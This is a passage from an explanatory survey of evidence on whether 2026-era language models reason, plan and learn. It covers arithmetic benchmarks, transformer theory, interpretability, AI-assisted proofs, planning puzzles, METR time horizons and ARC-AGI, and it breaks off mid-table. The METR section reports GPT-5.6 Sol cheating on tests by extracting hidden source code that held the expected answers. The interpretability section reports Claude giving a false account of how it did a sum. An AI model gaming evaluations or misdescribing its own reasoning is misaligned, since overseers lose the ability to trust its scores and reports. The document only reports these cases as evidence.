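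Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that someone who understands a question doesn't get it right only 80% of the time. They argued that a solver that can answer the original question should always be able to answer a copy with different names, and Gemma 2 9B could not. They acknowledged that the declines were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard requires near-perfect accuracy. They conceded that people also miscopy numbers, but thought this was very rare on such simple questions.

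A reanalysis of 20 of the models supports the critics on most of them. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) allowed for differences in difficulty between questions and found a significant change in only eight models. They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Another model, Phi-2, showed no significant decline when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. The researchers could find no explanation except learned patterns for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral. All 20 models were small by today's standards.

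*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues had not examined, on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as far as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be chance, even for the version of GPT-4o that Apple had tested.

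Many of the original errors may therefore have come from sensible readings of confusing questions. But the filter kept clauses that a language model could recognise as irrelevant, so it may have removed some of the clauses that fool language models. Ambiguity also doesn't justify the kiwi answer, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

Models are still inconsistent when hard mathematics is reworded. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded theorems. On the hard ones, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent, but they still scored 17.3% and 17.6% on the paper's measure of inconsistency. The best ordinary model was close behind at 19.9%.

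### What written steps make possible

Theory helps explain why reasoning models might do better. Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once but can use only the results of earlier layers. A single pass can therefore perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, however long the question is.

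Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth in which each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps inside TC⁰. The class includes sorting a list and multiplying long numbers, but *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that it probably doesn't include finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network.

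Another problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is composing a long list of permutations, or rearrangements. Imagine five cups in the order ABCDE and these instructions:

1. Swap the first and third cups, which gives CBADE.
2. Move the last cup to the front, which gives ECBAD.
3. Swap the second and fourth cups, which gives EABCD.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) uses permutations as an example. The task is to work out the final order of a set of items after a series of instructions to rearrange them. This is easy with three instructions. With thousands, a model that must give the final order at once has to fit all the rearranging into its fixed number of layers. A model that can write out the order after each instruction, as its chain of thought, only has to apply one instruction at a time to the order it has just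 written.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps expand the range of problems transformers can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. P includes finding routes, composing permutations and most everyday computing.

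These results matter less in practice than they may seem to. A network could shorten the cup problem by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on, which would reduce 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer network could do 20 rounds, enough for about a million instructions. The limit might therefore lie beyond any list that a person would type. Merrill and Sabharwal's results are also about what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. Most experts assume that permutations lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Most also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different assumption about hard problems, until AI refuted it in October 2026.

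Even so, the theory shows that a chain of thought can be part of the computation, because writing out steps lets a fixed network carry out calculations of any length. It does not show that a model used any particular chain to reach its answer.

Models can also do a good deal without writing out their steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without visible steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Safety researchers quoted in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

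### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look directly at how a model reaches an answer. They record the activity of its neurons, the small units that make up each layer, then change that activity and see how the answer changes.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how open models such as Llama 3 answer short sums in a single pass. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each follow a partial rule. One neuron might respond when the result falls within a certain range, and another when it ends in certain digits. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. One neuron in the study favoured 5, 05, 005 and 905, among others. No single neuron determines the answer, but the right number usually fits the most rules and so gets the highest score.

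Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar method in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

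This is hard to classify as either reasoning or pattern matching. The network did not look up the answer to 36 + 59, and it used the same rule for last digits in other contexts, such as calculating the year of a journal from its volume number. But partial rules may not extend far. In Ivanova and colleagues' test of addition, two small models became less accurate as the numbers got longer and the sums needed more carrying, whereas the school method works for numbers of any length if the person is careful.

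Lindsey and colleagues also traced a two-step inference. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared first and then led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity representing California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had simply memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", the replacement should not have changed the answer to Sacramento.

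The researchers also found planning in a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before Claude began the second, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. These are clear cases of intermediate steps that affect the result, but they are among the method's successes. It gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

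### The mathematics of 2026

A proof that nobody has found before can't be in a model's training data. In 2026, models helped find several such proofs, including some for famous problems.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

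An earlier attempt had failed but accidentally produced a useful result. In August, Claude raised the best known lower bound in a related question about the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company did not expect its techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

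People seem to have contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any combination of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions. Clever methods need fewer steps than trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but according to the hypothesis the exponent must still grow in proportion to *n*. In October 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic found methods whose exponent grows more slowly. If the exponent were √*n*, for example, a solver would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, which is still too many in practice but vastly fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

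OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input. This is strong evidence against simple imitation. Most specialists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which rules out such an algorithm, and many papers assumed it, so a model that only repeated what people usually write would have said that no such algorithm existed.

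Human ideas may still have mattered, since models learn existing techniques from the papers they train on, though mathematicians also build on earlier work. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. They were following a research programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

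### What a checker contributes

Sceptics reply that these successes come from a field where answers can be checked, a point Marcus made about Astra.

A checker can make an unreliable system look reliable. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets 1,000 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If a program checks each step and the model tries again after every failure, it will finish after about 1,010 attempts. A finished proof therefore shows that the whole system can find the right steps, but not that the model would rarely make mistakes without the checker. The checker can reject bad steps, but it cannot supply the good ones needed for a problem that has been open since 1859, and there are far too many possible steps to find them by random guessing.

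Success in mathematics is some evidence of ability in other fields, but a poor guide to how a model will handle a custody dispute or a company's hiring plan. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) notes that many real reasoning tasks have no automatic check, so developers can't use them directly for the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. It cites research in which training on mathematics improved performance in other fields more than imitating written solutions did, and other research in which the improvement was uneven.

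Computers can check solutions to a growing range of problems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an AI translation of the theorem's existing proof into a form that a computer can verify, and the prospect of readily checking all of mathematics. But the growth is mostly within mathematics and programming, and no similar program can decide, for example, whether a eulogy suits the person who died.

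### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), developed by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill.

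The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a group of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try, and counting a question as right if any of four tries succeeded raised this only to 97.9%. It therefore got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time.

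Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail because they lack an ability, since these models solve nearly every group of four questions at least once. But a model counts as solving a group if it gets any one of the four questions right, even if it always fails the other three. For Astra at least, most failures look like small, stable gaps in ability rather than lapses of attention. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes did.

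The gaps are mostly in vision. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including mistakes in counting objects and in judging position or direction. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the 16-answer measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. A model that miscounts the objects in an image can still reason correctly from the wrong number. These errors count against a model under any definition of AGI that includes perception, but they are weak evidence that it can't reason.

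Some errors do fit pattern matching. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. Fewer than 1% of all answers contained this mistake, although only some of the questions could have led to it. Models also made 132 mistakes while carrying out simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, so the answer did not depend on the steps.

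The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions kept for the exam, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 right in a row. People did worst at logic and best at vision, while the models did the reverse.

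### Does the either-or question survive?

The question has no single answer for a whole model. The same system can find a new proof and then give the stock answer to a riddle that has been altered to make that answer wrong. One such error doesn't prove that a model only matches patterns, because people make similar mistakes. Told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, some people say the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. One new proof doesn't settle the question either, since the model may still fail on the next problem.

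The question still makes sense for a particular skill, where it is about how widely a rule applies. A table of sums works only for the sums it contains. Claude's method, which combines a rough total with an exact last digit, works for many sums that may not have been in its training data, and the school method works for numbers of any length. No obvious point on this range separates pattern matching from reasoning. Bengio's requirement that a system understand new combinations of familiar parts can be tested without such a point, because a tester can measure how unfamiliar a combination has to be before the system fails.

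On that measure, the best models of late 2026 reason over a wide range in mathematics, and the changes to school arithmetic problems that caused difficulty for 2024 models now have little effect. Their range is much narrower when they reason about images, and there is too little evidence to judge it on open-ended problems with no agreed answer. Planning puzzles allow a more exact test, because a tester can keep the rules the same and add one step at a time until the model fails.

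## Can current models plan and carry out long tasks?

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal by predicting what each action will do. Finishing a long task is a different ability, because a poor planner may still finish one by trying things until something works. Researchers study planning with puzzles that have exact rules, and long tasks with software projects that take people hours or days.

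### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a classic problem in automated planning, the field that writes programs to find plans. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Each of its four actions has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can act. The last column gives the names that researchers use to disguise the problem:

| Action | Preconditions | Disguised name |
|---|---|---|
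| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | Attack X |
| Put down X | The hand is holding X | Succumb X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand is holding X, and nothing is on Y | Overcome X from Y |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | Feast X from Y |

Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

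1. Unstack C from A. The hand now holds C.
2. Put down C. All three blocks are on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. Half the goal is now true.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The puzzle is harder than it looks, because working on the two parts of the goal one at a time can fail in either order. If the hand clears A and puts it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C while C is still on A, A ends up under two blocks. A planner has to anticipate this conflict. With three blocks there are only 13 arrangements, so a program can check them all, but with ten there are about 59 million.

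In the disguised version, "X is on Y" becomes "X craves Y", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and so on. C craves A at the start, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C. The solution is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, and overcome A from B. A search program solves this the same way it solves the original, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

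### Kambhampati's argument

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) turned problems of this kind into a test for language models. Most earlier claims that models could plan relied on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. A model asked to plan a wedding can draw on thousands of published checklists, and nobody carries out the plan to see whether it works. In Blocksworld, a program can check every step of a plan.

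Early models did badly. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 problems with at most five blocks, and about 4% of the disguised versions. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State University group that built PlanBench, concluded that language models do "approximate retrieval". On this account, a model produces something that resembles the plans in its training data. The result often looks right, but the model has not checked whether each action is possible at that point in the plan.

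Models do worse when the words in a problem are replaced, which supports Kambhampati's view but doesn't rule out every other explanation. People would also be confused by having to "feast" one block from another, and would make more mistakes. But a patient person could translate the words back and solve nearly all of these small problems.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did better than earlier models. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati found in 2024 that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only about 24% of problems with six to 20 blocks, and it usually failed to notice when a problem had no solution. The researchers treated o1 as a new kind of system that did more than retrieve, but thought it was still far from reliable.

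Kambhampati's remedy is to pair the model with an outside verifier. The model proposes a plan, a conventional program checks it and reports the first broken rule, and the model tries again. GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems this way within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the disguised ones. It did much worse when it checked its own plans, because it often approved faulty ones. The verifier guarantees that an accepted plan follows the rules, but someone must first write those rules in a formal language, which is easy for stacking blocks but very hard for a task like planning a wedding.

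### Models against planning programs

By 2026 the best models could compete with specialised planners without a verifier to help them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, an article they later updated with newer models, used eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They wrote 45 new tasks of each kind so that no model could have seen them. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems stop at five blocks, while these have up to 477. Each model received the rules, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and had to write a complete, valid plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

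| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the problems were disguised with random names. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, for instance by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. Recognition can't explain why the drop was so small, even though memories of similar puzzles could have helped with those four kinds, because the model solved seven fewer tasks among them and seven fewer among the four kinds it never recognised.

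How the models plan is less clear. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method wastes moves but always works, and it requires much less looking ahead than searching for a short plan. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that repeat the same actions. When the task was making sandwiches for a group of children, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and the best planner solved 31. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a careless push can make the goal impossible to reach, Gemini solved 15 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

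That pattern suggests a system that is good at finding a recipe but weaker at searching through alternatives, although not every result fits. A simple recipe also exists for moving passengers by lift, yet Gemini missed nine of those tasks and the planners missed none. The planners were also limited to one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task, and they often finished in seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory to run. The test accepted any valid plan, and planning programs are still well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

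### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail when puzzles get long enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on increasingly hard versions of Blocksworld, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and the Tower of Hanoi. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain point every model scored zero. As they neared that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit.

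The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The method fits in a sentence: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

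The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least seven moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't make the method harder to find, so a model that fails at ten disks may only have made a slip somewhere. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will finish five disks without an error 97% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. This drop looks like a collapse in reasoning on a graph, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

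Apple's researchers had evidence that slips did not fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in a river crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is widely available online, so recall could explain the difference. When the researchers gave the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method, since they no longer had to find it.

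Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

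The complaint about river crossings is correct, but output limits explain less of the models' failure. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 Apple allowed. Solutions exceed that limit only from 13 disks, and the models were failing by ten. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles that summer. Models still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable puzzles.

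Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with no special training in reasoning. For each move, they gave the model the current position and the strategy, and chose the move by a vote among several calls. The model did not have to plan, because the researchers had supplied the method and broken up the task. The result shows that software around a model can compensate for its errors. A model can also produce long solutions alone. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift problem.

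### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what they can do by how long the same work takes people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

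METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. To find the length of most tasks, METR pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

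*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and *b* is about 0.59. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 70 minutes, and its chance of success falls to 50% at 12 hours and 40% at 24 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

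| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

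The 80% column is more useful than the 50% column to an employer who needs dependable work. Opus 4.6 has about twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

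### A measure near its limit

The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR (2026) later suggested that correcting for errors in task length could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

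The growth in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that no variation in method changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

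Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

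In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than people close to the work expected. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that in January she guessed that, by the end of the year, the best model would be able to complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would be more than 40 hours.

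In the same update, the models did much worse on work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do its own researchers' work. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users).

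If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and its success rate falls as steeply with task length as Opus 4.6's, it should succeed at more than 80% of three-hour tasks, not 46%. Much of the gap probably comes from how METR and OpenAI define a task. METR's tasks contain everything the worker needs to know, and its human times come from people new to the project. OpenAI's researchers already know their own code and the reasons behind it. A job that takes one of them three hours might take a newcomer two days, and the agent, like the newcomer, starts without that knowledge.

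Over a six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An intervention could be as small as granting access to a file, but a researcher might also tell the agent that its whole approach was wrong, and so do some of the planning.

### Planning or persistence?

METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Nobody could plan all of this in advance, because the later problems aren't yet known. Suppose 50 bugs appear one after another and each attempted fix works one time in four. An agent will finish in about 200 attempts without thinking more than one step ahead, as long as it runs the tests after every attempt, keeps a record of what it has tried and doesn't give up.

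Agents rely on tools for much of their record of a long task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes when its input fills up and search earlier parts of the session for a requirement or an old test result. People also write things down, so this is no reason to discount the work. Whether an agent succeeded by planning or by persistence doesn't matter under a definition based on jobs, but it does under LeCun's, because his machine has to predict the results of its actions before it takes them.

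Agents also do better when results are easy to check, since an agent can persist only if it can tell that it has not finished. METR found in earlier work that agents' success dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The failures at designing new tests of AI fit this explanation. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because the agents usually failed to write inference code even though engineers can test such code by running it. Some of that work may be hard for other reasons, such as needing a coherent design across many files.

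The better evidence of planning comes from tests that penalize trial and error. Corrêa and colleagues accepted one plan per task and gave no feedback, so a model could correct a mistake only within its own chain of thought. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action, and Astra needed fewer than most people. Both tests use small worlds with fixed rules. A tester could also penalize trial and error in software tasks by counting each run of the code's tests against a fixed limit. This would have little effect on an agent that had been planning, but one that had relied on repeated attempts would reach the limit.

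## Do current models learn new tasks, and keep what they learn?

The best language models can now pick up some unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do, but they are much worse at keeping what they learn. Their weights usually don't change while they work, so anything they find out is lost unless software outside the network saves it. The ARC-AGI tests measure only how well a system learns within a task.

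### The ARC-AGI record

For four years, language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but the scores come from hidden ones. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 showed a "novel task adaptation ability" that earlier GPT models had lacked.

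ARC-AGI-2, released three months later, brought scores back down. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 could solve almost none of the new puzzles. By December 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). The company Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but also the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

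Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, Gemini Pro led with 0.37%, according to Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, GPT-6 Astra 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 100% in November. The scoring exaggerates this rise, because it squares the ratio of human actions to the model's. A model that finished every level in three times the human number of actions would score only 11%. But the early models must have failed most levels outright, because any model that finished every level within the limit of five times the human number would have scored at least 4%.

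### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recordings of the games to show what went wrong in spring 2026, when the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus had identified which action turned the bucket and which dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle.

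Winning one level could make a model do worse on the next. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting as if a click teleported its character, which was wrong but happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but didn't act on it. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-5.5's official runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that prompted it for explanations.

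### What Astra did differently

In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact set of symbols. One note from a game with extending arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models invent notation, but none as precise or dense.

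In a separate trial, Astra could write and run programs. For tu93, the maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth compared predictions with what happened in the game. Such a check might have corrected Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption about teleportation. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

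Even without those programs, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need to explore more than people even when it succeeded.

### The cost of forgetting between moves

Those results come from the harness that preserves Astra's reasoning, whereas the standard one keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons (costs are to the nearest $1,000):

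| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
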